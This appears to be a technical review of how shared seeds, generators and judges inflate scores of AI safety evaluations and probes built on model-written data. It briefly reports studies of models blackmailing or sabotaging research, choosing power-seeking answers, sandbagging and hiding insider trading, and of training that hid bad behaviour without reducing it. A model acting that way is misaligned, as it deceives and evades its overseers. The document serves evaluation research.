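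Generating more text doesn't solve the labelling problem. A language model can quickly write a thousand role-played lies, but Smith and colleagues' doubts about role-play apply to each one.

### From seed examples to a finished test

An early example is *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, which Perez and colleagues published in 2022. Its dataset on risks from advanced AI has about 24,500 multiple-choice questions in 16 categories, such as the inclination to seek power. People wrote roughly a third of the questions, and a language model wrote the rest from a description of each category and 160 examples that researchers at the AI company Anthropic wrote by hand. The model wrote one question per call and used a separate call to label which answer showed the behaviour. Crowd workers checked some of the results.

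*Improving Model-Written Evals for AI Safety Benchmarking* describes a newer version of this method. For the power-seeking category, the researchers wrote ten examples. In each prompt, they included five of these, chosen at random, and one of 15 instructions meant to create variety, such as to set the question in a particular historical period. The model then wrote 40 questions at a time and marked the answer that showed power-seeking. A second model graded each question from 1 to 10, and the researchers discarded those graded below 7.

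*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) automates whole conversations from a researcher's description of a behaviour, to which the researcher can add example transcripts. The first stage determines what to measure, the second writes scenarios, and the third plays them out with the model under test while simulating the user and any software tools. In the last stage, a judge model scores each conversation from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour appeared. It can also score how unrealistic the conversation was, so that researchers can filter out poor tests. A diversity setting controls the share of scenarios that are new. At 0.2, a set of 50 tests consists of ten base scenarios and four altered versions of each.

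These two projects produce tests for whole models, while McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, used a similar process to make training data for a probe. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o write pairs of situations, one high-stakes and one low-stakes, and then write messages for each situation that varied in tone, length, language and style. GPT-4o then scored the messages for stakes, and the team dropped the ambiguous ones, leaving about 8,000.

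### How test information can reach a classifier

In data like these, the situation is the parent example and the messages are its synthetic examples. A random split would put messages about the same situation in both the training and test sets. If a training message about a chemical plant poisoning a beach is labelled "high-stakes", a classifier can label a test message about the same situation correctly because it also mentions the beach.

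A model can infer the label from recognising the seed only if all the seed's variants have the same label, as with voice recordings of people who are either depressed or not. Some datasets avoid this by pairing examples with opposite labels. In three of Checkervarty's four test sets for harmful replies, each prompt comes with one harmful and one harmless reply, so a probe that detects only the topic scores at chance.

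Pairing does not fully prevent leakage. In *RXSynth*, Eslamloo and Roy (2026) started with 170 real pairs of faulty and repaired Java code. A language model generated each new pair from one or two of these seed pairs, and 4,275 new pairs passed the team's checks. The team trained classifiers on the synthetic code and tested them on the real code. When the training data included synthetic code generated from the test seeds, a random forest told faulty from repaired code with an AUC of 0.83. When the team excluded that code, the AUC was below 0.6. Every seed had both a faulty and a repaired version, so recognising the seed was not enough to classify the code, but the classifier could still learn what separated the two versions of that particular piece of code.

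A safety research team could make the same error if it had only a few real transcripts of deception, asked a model for hundreds of variants, trained a probe on those variants, and then tested it on the original transcripts. This is the closest match to training on SMOTE points that have a parent in the test set.

A milder version occurs when researchers describe the test set to the generator. Checkervarty compared a general prompt with a detailed one that listed the kinds of conversation in the test sets. It presents the detailed prompt as a simulation of a company that knows what its traffic looks like, which is legitimate. A team that can't describe its future traffic should expect results closer to those from the general prompt.

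Even with separate seeds, the training and test sets can share patterns from the model that generated both. McKenzie and colleagues found that GPT-4o's first attempts relied too much on certain words. They removed the worst cases, but a classifier that only counted words was still 88.9% accurate on the training data. It associated "crisis" and "emergency" with high stakes, and "minor" and "delightful" with low stakes. Their finished probe gave a false alarm when somebody asked about collecting a food delivery through an emergency exit, but not after the team removed the word "emergency".

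The problem is worst when a model writes one class and people write the other. In the power-seeking questions from 2022, a linear boundary based on numerical summaries of the text could separate model-written from human-written items with 99% accuracy, though the researchers who measured this had trouble telling them apart by eye. A deception detector trained on generated lies and real honest chats could learn to identify who wrote the text, just as a classifier can learn to spot SMOTE points.

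The analogy with a GAN trained on all the data is weaker here because a GAN passes on what it learned from the test cases, whereas a general-purpose language model has usually never seen them. A style shared by the training and test examples is therefore mostly a mismatch between the test and the claim, like testing on people who are also in the training set. Splitting the data by seed can't remove this mismatch. Templates can cause it too, even without a generator. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) discusses how a probe trained on simple statements about cities and translations can perform poorly in chat conversations.

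The labels can also come from the generator. GPT-4o wrote and filtered the training messages for the high-stakes probe and labelled the training and test data. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may have learned GPT-4o's idea of high stakes. If GPT-4o makes consistent labelling errors, the probe is scored as correct when it reproduces them.

### Models that only take the test

Most users of model-written evaluations put the questions to a finished model and count the answers. They don't train anything on the questions, so it doesn't matter for leakage if 40 of them come from one seed.

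The model can still have an unfair advantage if its developer trained it on similar items. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) did this on purpose in *Teaching Claude Why*. The evaluation they used tempts a model to blackmail someone or sabotage research to reach its goal. They had Anthropic's model Claude generate tens of thousands of similarly structured scenarios and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on responses that resisted the temptation. The rate of bad behaviour on the evaluation fell from 22% to about 3% with the best responses, and to about 1% with more data. But this kind of training did not reduce misalignment on separate automated audits.

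Kutasov and colleagues consider it risky because it makes bad behaviour harder to detect but not much rarer. The low score was accurate for scenarios of that type but misleading as evidence about the model's general behaviour. Training on conversations in which users ask for advice about their own ethical dilemmas achieved the same improvement with a twenty-eighth of the data, and the resulting model did better on an older version of the audits.

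Developers can also leak information into an evaluation through the choices they make while building it. Gupta and colleagues repeatedly refined their judge's instructions after reading transcripts. They then scored 40 transcripts by hand and compared the scores from 11 judge models with their own. Claude Opus 4.1 agreed most closely, with a rank correlation of 0.86. The researchers think this model and the runner-up did well partly because the instructions had been adapted to those two models' failures. The comparison therefore favours these two over the other nine, even though nobody trained a judge on the transcripts.

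A model may also be tested on questions written by a model from its own family. Gupta and colleagues used Opus 4.1 for every stage of their benchmarks, including the judging, and tested 16 models, some of them Claude models. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) and *Silencer* (2025) both found that models do better on benchmarks they generated themselves. This bias can occur without shared seeds, so it has no close counterpart in the medical studies.

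### Fifty seeds with forty variants each

Suppose a team wants to train a probe to detect deceptive replies. It writes 25 deceptive and 25 honest seed examples and has a language model make 40 variants of each, for a total of 2,000 items. Every variant keeps the label of its seed. The team then randomly assigns 80% of the items to the training set and the remaining 400 to the test set.

Each test item shares its seed with 39 other items, and on average about 31 of those are in the training set. The chance that none are is practically zero. A probe that had only learned to recognise the 50 seeds and memorised the label of each would therefore get every test item right, but do no better than chance on a new seed.

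Suppose the team holds out ten whole seeds instead. The test set again has 400 items, and none has a sibling in training. If the true accuracy is 95%, the usual formula for the standard error gives

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.95\cdot 0.05}{400}} = 0.011,$$

or 1.1 percentage points. This assumes 400 independent items. If the variants of a seed always succeed or fail together, there are only ten independent results, and the standard error is

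$$\sqrt{\frac{0.95\cdot 0.05}{10}} = 0.069,$$

or 6.9 points.

Real data will usually lie somewhere in between. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors, which take into account how strongly results within a group agree. With the same number of variants m for each seed, n items in total, and a correlation ρ between the results for two variants of one seed, the standard error is

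$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\,\bigl(1+(m-1)\rho\bigr)},$$

where p is the accuracy. For the ten held-out seeds, this works out as follows:

| Correlation between variants | Standard error | Equivalent number of independent items |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 points | 400 |
| 0.1 | 2.4 points | 82 |
| 0.5 | 4.9 points | 20 |
| 1 | 6.9 points | 10 |

Even a weak correlation more than doubles the standard error. On a real reading-comprehension test with several questions per passage, Miller found a clustered standard error three times as large as the naive one. *evalci* (2026) presents a Python library that calculates clustered standard errors, and notes that researchers have mostly reported evaluation scores without error bars.

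The clustered formula is also unreliable with only ten seeds. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against standard formulas of this kind with fewer than a few hundred data points. In the constructed example, if variants of the same seed always succeed or fail together, the measured accuracy must be a multiple of 10%, so it can't be 95%. All ten seeds succeed about 60% of the time, and the team then measures 100% accuracy with an apparent error of zero. But a probe with a true accuracy of 74% would also get all ten right about one time in 20.

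The same arithmetic applies when generated data is used only to test a model. When Gupta and colleagues made five versions of each of ten scenarios, some scenarios consistently elicited the behaviour and others consistently did not. Fifty such conversations therefore contain less information than 50 unrelated ones. For each published benchmark, they generated three sets of 100 distinct conversations. The variation between sets includes chance differences in which scenarios the model wrote, although three sets give only a rough estimate of that variation.

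### Splitting the seeds before generation

The direct remedy is to divide the seeds first and generate the training and test items separately. Splitting by seed afterwards works only if each item has one seed. In the newer recipe for power-seeking questions, each prompt contains five of the ten hand-written examples. Two random prompts share at least one example in 251 of 252 cases, so the questions, like SMOTE points, can't be divided into unrelated groups afterwards. A team training a probe on these questions would have to reserve, say, five examples for the training prompts and five for the test prompts. Each set of questions would then draw on fewer examples and probably be less varied.

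A team using cross-validation has to either generate new training data for every fold or discard the items whose seeds are in the test fold. Eslamloo and Roy recorded the source of every synthetic pair and discarded the affected pairs in each of five folds. In their experiment on single pieces of code, this left 2,609 to 3,355 of the 4,275 pairs for training, a loss of 22% to 39%. Each fold held out only about a fifth of the original bugs, but the loss was larger because a pair with two seeds had to be discarded if either seed was in the test fold.

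In the constructed example, five-fold cross-validation with ten seeds per fold would test the probe on all 50 seeds. Even if variants of the same seed always succeeded or failed together, the standard error would fall from 6.9 to about 3.1 points. The team could reduce it further by writing 500 seeds by hand, ten times as many, and generating four variants of each. It would still have 2,000 items, and a test on 100 held-out seeds would have a standard error of at most 2.2 points.

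Searching for near-duplicates is easier than splitting by seed but can't replace it. *When Does Synthetic Patent Data Help?* (2026) filtered out generated training documents that were too similar to real test documents, which removed 0.3% to 0.8% of the generated documents. In the bug dataset, no synthetic piece of code shared even half of its five-token sequences with a seed, yet allowing descendants of test seeds into the training set raised the AUC by more than 0.2.

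A team can check a finished dataset by running the shuffled-label test with one random label per seed, if it recorded which seed each item came from.

### Another generator or real test items

A second language model can write the test set, so that the classifier can't rely on patterns specific to the first model's text. Checkervarty used four generators, which also helps show how much results depend on any one of them. But language models may produce some of the same patterns, and a new generator can change the subject of the test as well as its style. When Gupta and colleagues asked for scenarios about political bias, GPT-5 wrote largely neutral ones, while Grok 4 wrote more with a Democratic slant than any other model. A lower score on a second generator's items may therefore reflect harder or different questions.

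Real or human-written test items remove the shared style. McKenzie and colleagues tested their probe on six outside datasets, five of them with text from people, and the average AUC was about 0.92, compared with over 0.99 on generated test data. GPT-4o still supplied the labels, which the researchers checked by annotating 20 items from each dataset by hand. Their annotations matched GPT-4o's labels on 87% of the items and each other's on 78%, so GPT-4o's labels were reasonable. However, the test sets contained only cases that GPT-4o rated as clear, which probably made them easier than ordinary traffic.

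Collecting such items takes time, and for strategic deception there may be none whose labels are certain. People also write bad questions. *Improving Model-Written Evals for AI Safety Benchmarking* found missing answers and other errors in both the human-written and the model-written parts of the 2022 dataset. A judge model gave the human-written questions an average grade of 7.2, compared with 8.1 for the model-written ones. The two parts sometimes led to opposite conclusions. For example, Claude 3 Haiku chose the power-seeking answer in 25% of the human-written questions and 88% of the model-written ones. This gap alone doesn't show which set measures power-seeking better.

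### Large generated sets

Generating more variants per seed enlarges a dataset without adding seeds, so a dataset with 8,000 generated messages may still be a small sample. In Roth's experiments, the inflation from oversampling shrank as datasets grew, but the larger datasets contained more real cases. In the constructed example, generating 400 variants per seed instead of 40 would reduce the naive standard error from 1.1 to 0.3 points, while the worst case would stay at 6.9.

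Probes also have many inputs, because a large language model represents each token (a word or part of one) with several thousand numbers. Even a linear probe could therefore fit 1,600 training items with arbitrary labels, much as linear models memorised participants in the brain-connectivity data. A probe trained with early stopping or a penalty on large weights may gain much less from siblings.

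In Checkervarty's learning curves, additional items of the same kind quickly became less useful. For a given kind of conversation, a probe typically achieved half of its possible improvement with 7 to 11 generated examples of that kind. Real conversations gave similar figures, from 9 to 17, so this doesn't prove that the rest of the generated examples were near-copies. But it does mean that the total number of items is a poor guide to how much a dataset covers.

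The objection is stronger when a large set comes from many unrelated seeds. McKenzie and colleagues varied the topic (using dozens), the kind of user and the possible harm. If a set has thousands of separate situations and only a few messages about each, few other items share a test item's situation, and the usual standard error is nearly right. A random split may then do little harm, though splitting by situation has almost no downside. The generator's style is a separate problem, because every additional item from the same model and prompt shares it.

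## What has been measured with language-model-generated data

Training on reworded test questions can raise a language model's benchmark score by tens of percentage points, and text-overlap filters miss most such questions. Judge models also tend to give higher scores to models trained on the judge's own answers. The evidence is more limited for safety probes. They usually score lower on data unlike their training data, but a change in the kind of text can cause this drop without any leakage. Probes for high-stakes requests transfer well to new data. A comparison of a random split with a split by seed on the same model-written safety data is hard to find.

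### Reworded test questions in the training data

An early demonstration comes from Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*. They had a language model such as GPT-4 reword the questions of three benchmarks, trained other models on the reworded versions, and tested them on the originals. This resembles training on SMOTE points made from test cases. The benchmarks were MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects), GSM-8K (school maths problems) and HumanEval (164 programming tasks). Accuracy rose sharply on all three:

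| Benchmark | Model | Before | After training on reworded questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Llama 2 7B | 45.3% | 88.5% |
| MMLU | Llama 2 13B | 54.8% | 89.9% |
| GSM-8K | Llama 2 13B | 28.7% | 95.3% |
| HumanEval | CodeLlama 13B | 36.0% | 81.1% |

Translating the MMLU questions into Chinese worked just as well, with 91.1% for the smaller model.

These scores are close to a worst case, because every test question had a relative in the training data and, on MMLU, the models went through that data 16 times. Without a comparison group of test questions that had no relative, the experiment also can't show whether the models memorised answers or got better at that type of question.

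*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) separated these two effects. The researchers randomly split each benchmark in half, trained the open model Olmo 3 on copies or rewritten versions of one half, and tested it on both halves. The benchmarks included MuSR (reasoning about stories such as murder mysteries), MBPP (short Python exercises) and ZebraLogic (logic puzzles).

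| Benchmark (accuracy before) | Training data | Half with relatives in training | Other half |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR (66.0%) | Exact copies | 87.9% | 87.3% |
| MuSR | Rewritten | 87.5% | 87.9% |
| MBPP (46.4%) | Exact copies | 63.0% | 48.8% |
| MBPP | Rewritten | 55.1% | 53.6% |
| ZebraLogic (36.9%) | Exact copies | 48.4% | 43.4% |
| ZebraLogic | Paraphrased | 39.2% | 36.2% |

The MuSR row for rewritten questions shows the best of three kinds of rewriting. The other two gave about 86% on both halves. Some other rewritings of ZebraLogic had no effect, and one lowered accuracy to 28%.

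The difference between the last two columns estimates how much a model gains from training on exact copies or rewritten versions of the test question itself. The difference is 14 points for exact copies of MBPP exercises. For rewritten questions it is at most 3 points, which could be noise.

Nearly all of the gain of about 20 points on MuSR must therefore come from something else. The model may have learned the question format and the kind of reasoning required, partly from the worked solutions, which Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model, had written. Splitting the data by seed would not remove this gain, because it also appears on questions that have no related question in the training data.

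Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalisation, because accuracy on a related benchmark of detective stories stayed at about 28%. But Olmo 3 already scored close to chance on that benchmark, so the lack of improvement is only weak evidence that the model learned nothing more general.

They then tried a lower dose. They replaced 500 of 10,000 ordinary training examples with rewritten MuSR questions, four for each question in one half of the benchmark. After ten passes through the data, these models beat ones trained on clean data by the following margins, in percentage points:

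| Model | Half with relatives in training | Other half |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 16.9 | 11.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 13.2 | 9.9 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 15.3 | 11.4 |

Relatives of the test question itself account for only 3 to 6 of these points. Part of Olmo's lead on the other half also arose because the clean model fell from 57.4% to 51.0% between the fifth and tenth passes.

Spiesberger and colleagues consider this dose realistic because they estimate that about four in 10,000 training examples are equivalent to any given MBPP exercise. That estimate may be much too high for other benchmarks. Programmers often write the same short functions, but the team found no natural equivalents of MuSR questions in the Olmo data it searched.

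### What text-overlap filters catch

Developers often search training data for word sequences that also occur in test questions. Yang and colleagues found that a search for shared ten-word sequences caught none of the reworded questions they tried, partly because they had rewritten each question until an overlap filter no longer flagged it. When they asked a strong language model to compare each test question with the most similar training examples, it found nearly all the reworded questions.

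The filters also missed most duplicates that nobody had designed to evade them. Spiesberger and colleagues searched Olmo's training data for examples equivalent to test problems and ran the filters on the matches. The best single filter removed 6.5% of the matches for CodeForces, a set of competition programming problems. All the filters together removed 10.9% of the matches for CodeForces and 0.6% for MBPP.

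But the team defines duplicates broadly, to include any training example that teaches a model enough to solve the test problem, such as a website's function for flattening a nested list. Filters for copied text are unlikely to find these, and it is debatable whether training on them is an error.

Generated data can contain variants of test items even if nobody asked for them. Yang and colleagues found reworded versions of 21 of the 164 HumanEval tasks in CodeAlpaca, a training set generated by an OpenAI model. One of these tasks was to add the numbers from 1 to n, which a model could easily come up with on its own.

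Developers can also test for contamination by rewording a benchmark and checking whether a model's score falls. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) warns that this can mislead, because models are sensitive to wording even without contamination. Rewording improved some results and worsened others, which memorisation alone can't explain.

### Judges that favour their own students

When a language model grades other models' answers, it may favour models trained on its own writing. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested this with GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. Each wrote answers to the same 30,000 prompts, and the team trained a separate copy of a smaller "student" model on each set of answers. The students then answered questions from two benchmarks, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0, and the three large models compared the students' answers.

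The team's score compares two judges, i and j. If w_ii is the share of comparisons that student i wins with its own teacher as judge, and w_ij its share with the other judge, then

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{w_{ii}-\bar w_i}{\bar w_i}+\frac{w_{jj}-\bar w_j}{\bar w_j}\right),\qquad \bar w_i=\frac{w_{ii}+w_{ij}}{2}.$$

The score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini, with Mistral 7B as the student. If the two judges were equally biased, each student would win 61.8% of the comparisons judged by its own teacher and 38.2% of those judged by the other student's teacher.

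The score fell as the judge became less closely related to the model that wrote the training data:

| Relation between judge and writer of the training data | Score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The writer is itself a student of the judge | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family and series (such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo) | 8.9% |
| Same family, older series (such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo) | 2.8% |

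The last row could also be low because GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro are weaker judges. A judge that makes more random errors gives win rates closer to 50%, which lowers the score.

The effect also depended heavily on which models the team compared. The average score was between 16% and 28% for the pairs that included Gemini, but between −0.1% and 1.7% for the GPT-4o and Llama pair. The score measures disagreement between two judges, so it can be high even if only one of them is biased. This pattern would appear if Gemini alone had a strong bias, or if GPT-4o and Llama judged similarly.

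Part of the effect seems to come from writing style. When Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers to remove their style, the score for GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. The judges could not reliably recognise their own students' answers, but a small classifier trained to identify which of the three students had written an answer was right 82% of the time.

The team also compared GPT-4's judgements with human ones, using answers from models trained on GPT output. GPT-4 wrongly preferred these models more often than it wrongly rejected them, by 17.8 points. Adjusting its scores with separate calibration data reduced the gap to 7.3 points. GPT-4's errors therefore favoured these models, but the comparison did not include an unrelated judge. Any judge that favoured, say, long and polished answers might have made the same errors.

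The student learns to write in a way that the judge rates highly but learns nothing about the test questions, so this isn't leakage as defined here. The bias was smallest for questions with a definite answer, such as maths. If that pattern holds for safety evaluations, a judge deciding whether a model deleted a file should be less affected than one rating how manipulative a reply sounds.

### High-stakes probes on generated and real conversations

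McKenzie and colleagues don't describe keeping all messages about one situation on the same side of the split, so leakage may have contributed to their high-stakes probe's AUC of over 0.99 on generated messages. The AUC fell to 0.916 on outside datasets, but this drop doesn't measure the effect of leakage because those datasets differ from the generated messages in many other ways. For example, the generated messages averaged about 99 tokens, while the averages of the outside datasets ranged from 23 to 804.

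Llama 3.3 70B, which had never been trained on the generated messages, also scored below 0.99 on the outside data when the team asked it to classify each message. Its average AUC is 0.929 in the paper's text and 0.970 in one of the tables. Shared situations can't have helped this model, so the outside data are probably harder to classify.

The score of 0.916 is strong evidence that the probe had not merely memorised the training situations. None of the outside messages came from those situations, so a probe that had only memorised them would have scored about 0.5. A word-count classifier did much worse than the probe on the outside data, which suggests that the probe had learned more than which words GPT-4o tends to use. However, at a threshold that flags 1% of low-stakes messages, the probe caught only 43% of high-stakes ones.

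Checkervarty provides more evidence of good transfer. It tested probes trained on a few hundred generated conversations on separate evaluation sets. A search found no near-duplicates between the training and evaluation data, so copies of test conversations can't explain why these probes work. For high-stakes situations, the score leveled off at about 110 to 170 examples.

One of Checkervarty's comparisons, however, suggests that tests on generated data are too easy. Probes trained on one kind of conversation, such as medical notes, were tested on the other kinds from the same dataset. The median AUCs were:

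| What the probe detects | Generated conversations | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situations | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Harmful replies | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Replies that follow the instruction | 0.80 | 0.59 |

Transfer was better within the generated data by 0.11 to 0.21, although one of the "real" high-stakes datasets is itself synthetic. The training and test conversations were of different kinds, so closely related examples in the two sets are unlikely to explain the difference. Generated conversations may share a style that makes the classes easier to separate, or they may contain fewer borderline cases.

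The smaller number of real conversations, only about 70 of each kind, could also matter in the second and third rows. It can't easily explain the first row, where there were at least 274 real conversations of each kind, compared with about 150 generated ones.

A probe can also score very well by detecting where the examples came from. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.996 for a caption probe on data whose two classes came from different sources. The AUC fell to 0.730 after the researchers gave both classes the same formatting. A safety dataset with generated lies and real honest chats would also need the same formatting in both classes.

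### Deception and honesty probes

Deception probes transfer less reliably than high-stakes probes. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) tested probes on three settings that were absent from their training data. Two involve a model hiding that it traded on inside information, and the third involves sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs badly. The study also trained probes on data from each setting and scored them by five-fold cross-validation. These are the AUCs:

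| Test setting | Trained on other data | Trained on the same setting |
|---|---|---|
| Insider trading, when asked to confirm | 0.874 | 0.936 |
| Insider trading, in a report | 0.706 | 0.950 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.869 |

The model's internal activity therefore contained enough information to detect deception in all three settings, but the pattern the original probe had learned didn't fully carry over. This drop in performance reflects a change of distribution and would occur without any leakage. The scores in the right-hand column could still be inflated if closely related conversations fell into different folds. A researcher who saw only that column would greatly overestimate how well the probe would work in a new setting.

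In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026), Zolfaghari trained one version of each of five models on correct answers and another on incorrect ones, then trained probes to tell the versions apart. The probes' AUC was at least 0.9997. It fell to between 0.52 and 0.59 when the original kind of question was reworded, a drop that is hard to interpret because the AUC remained between 0.91 and 1.00 on a different set of exam questions.

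Zolfaghari concludes that the probes depend on the wording of the questions, which is hard to reconcile with their success on entirely different questions. Zolfaghari also notes that the models in the rewording test may have been trained with different settings after the original computing environment was lost. Different settings seem a more likely explanation for the drop than leakage or sensitivity to wording.

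### Splits by question, template and generator

Zolfaghari also compared ordinary folds with folds that kept all examples of each question together. For most models the AUC fell by less than 0.007, and the largest drop was 0.019. The data were benchmark questions rather than generated ones, and each question appeared with both a correct and an incorrect answer, so one would expect little inflation.

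In a control experiment, Zolfaghari found that short or repetitive answers had produced identical activity patterns in different folds. Grouping the duplicates in the same fold left the AUC at 0.99 to 1.00, because training leaves a recognisable trace in a model regardless of what the data contain. Duplicates across folds can therefore be a flaw even when they have almost no effect on the score.

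*When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) tested probes that detect false answers to questions about scientists. For one type of probe, a random split gave a higher AUC than a split that kept all questions about each scientist together. The random version also used a single test set instead of cross-validation, so overlap in scientists between the training and test data may not be the only cause of the difference.

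*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) contains the closest match to a split by seed. It uses GSM-Symbolic, in which a program puts new names and numbers into templates based on 100 maths questions. Qiu used some of the templates to predict how much scores on the others would vary. In the first version, most of the original questions behind the first group of templates also had templates in the second group, at different difficulty levels. Splitting by original question changed the main prediction only from 3.48 to 3.49, against a measured value of 3.52. But the study predicted the spread of scores, so there were no answers to memorise.

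Qiu's data are more useful for judging how much variants of one seed repeat each other. When a small maths model answered 100 problems from 100 templates, its score had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points across draws. With ten problems from each of ten templates, the standard deviation rose to 9.2 points. The correlation between variants of one template was about 0.74.

With that correlation, the 400 test items from ten held-out seeds in the earlier constructed example would provide about as much information as 13 independent items, and the standard error would be 6 points instead of 1.1. This estimate may be too pessimistic for other data. Qiu averaged 16 attempts per problem, which raises the correlation, and the typical correlation between programming tasks from the same code repository was only 0.03.

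There is even less evidence on holding out whole generators. *SynthSentry* (2026) tested a detector of model-written text, calibrated either with or without the model family that wrote the generated test documents. Without that family, the AUC rose by 0.017 and 0.031 for two families and fell by 0.080 for a third. With 12 real and 12 generated documents per test, all three changes could be due to chance.

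The Java bug experiment by Eslamloo and Roy is still the best direct evidence that shared seeds can inflate a classifier's score, though it concerned faulty code rather than model behaviour.

### An experiment that would settle it

To measure the effect of shared seeds on a safety probe, a team could keep the test messages fixed and change only the training set:

1. Have a language model write 800 unrelated situations, half high-stakes and half low-stakes, and ten messages about each.
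2. Take 400 of the situations, half of each class, and use five messages about each as the test set.
3. Train one probe on the other five messages about these same 400 situations.
4. Train a second probe on five messages about each of the remaining 400 situations.
5. Score both probes on the test set and subtract the second score from the first.

Both probes would be trained on 2,000 messages from the same generator, so the difference in their accuracy would estimate how much shared situations inflate it. The two conditions in the speech emotion audit, by contrast, differed in several ways. If the second probe were 90% accurate and always classified the messages about a given situation either all correctly or all incorrectly, the standard error of its accuracy would be 1.5 points, so an inflation of 5 points or more should be detectable.

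The team could then repeat the experiment with fewer situations and more messages about each. The inflation might be negligible with 400 situations and large with 20, and researchers could use the results to decide how many seeds they need.

Measuring the effect of a shared generator requires two generators, A and B, and separate situations for training and testing. *RoSE* (2025) already trains a classifier on one model's data and tests it on data from other models, in order to choose the best generator. Adding tests on each generator's own data would give four scores. If s_AB is the score of a probe trained on A's messages and tested on B's, the advantage of a shared generator is

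$$\frac{(s_{AA}+s_{BB})-(s_{AB}+s_{BA})}{2}.$$

Suppose the probe trained on A scores 0.99 on A's messages and 0.91 on B's, while the probe trained on B scores 0.97 on A's and 0.93 on B's. Both probes do worse on B's messages, so those messages are probably harder, and the change of generator probably explains only part of the first probe's drop of 0.08. The formula gives an advantage of only 0.02 for a shared generator.
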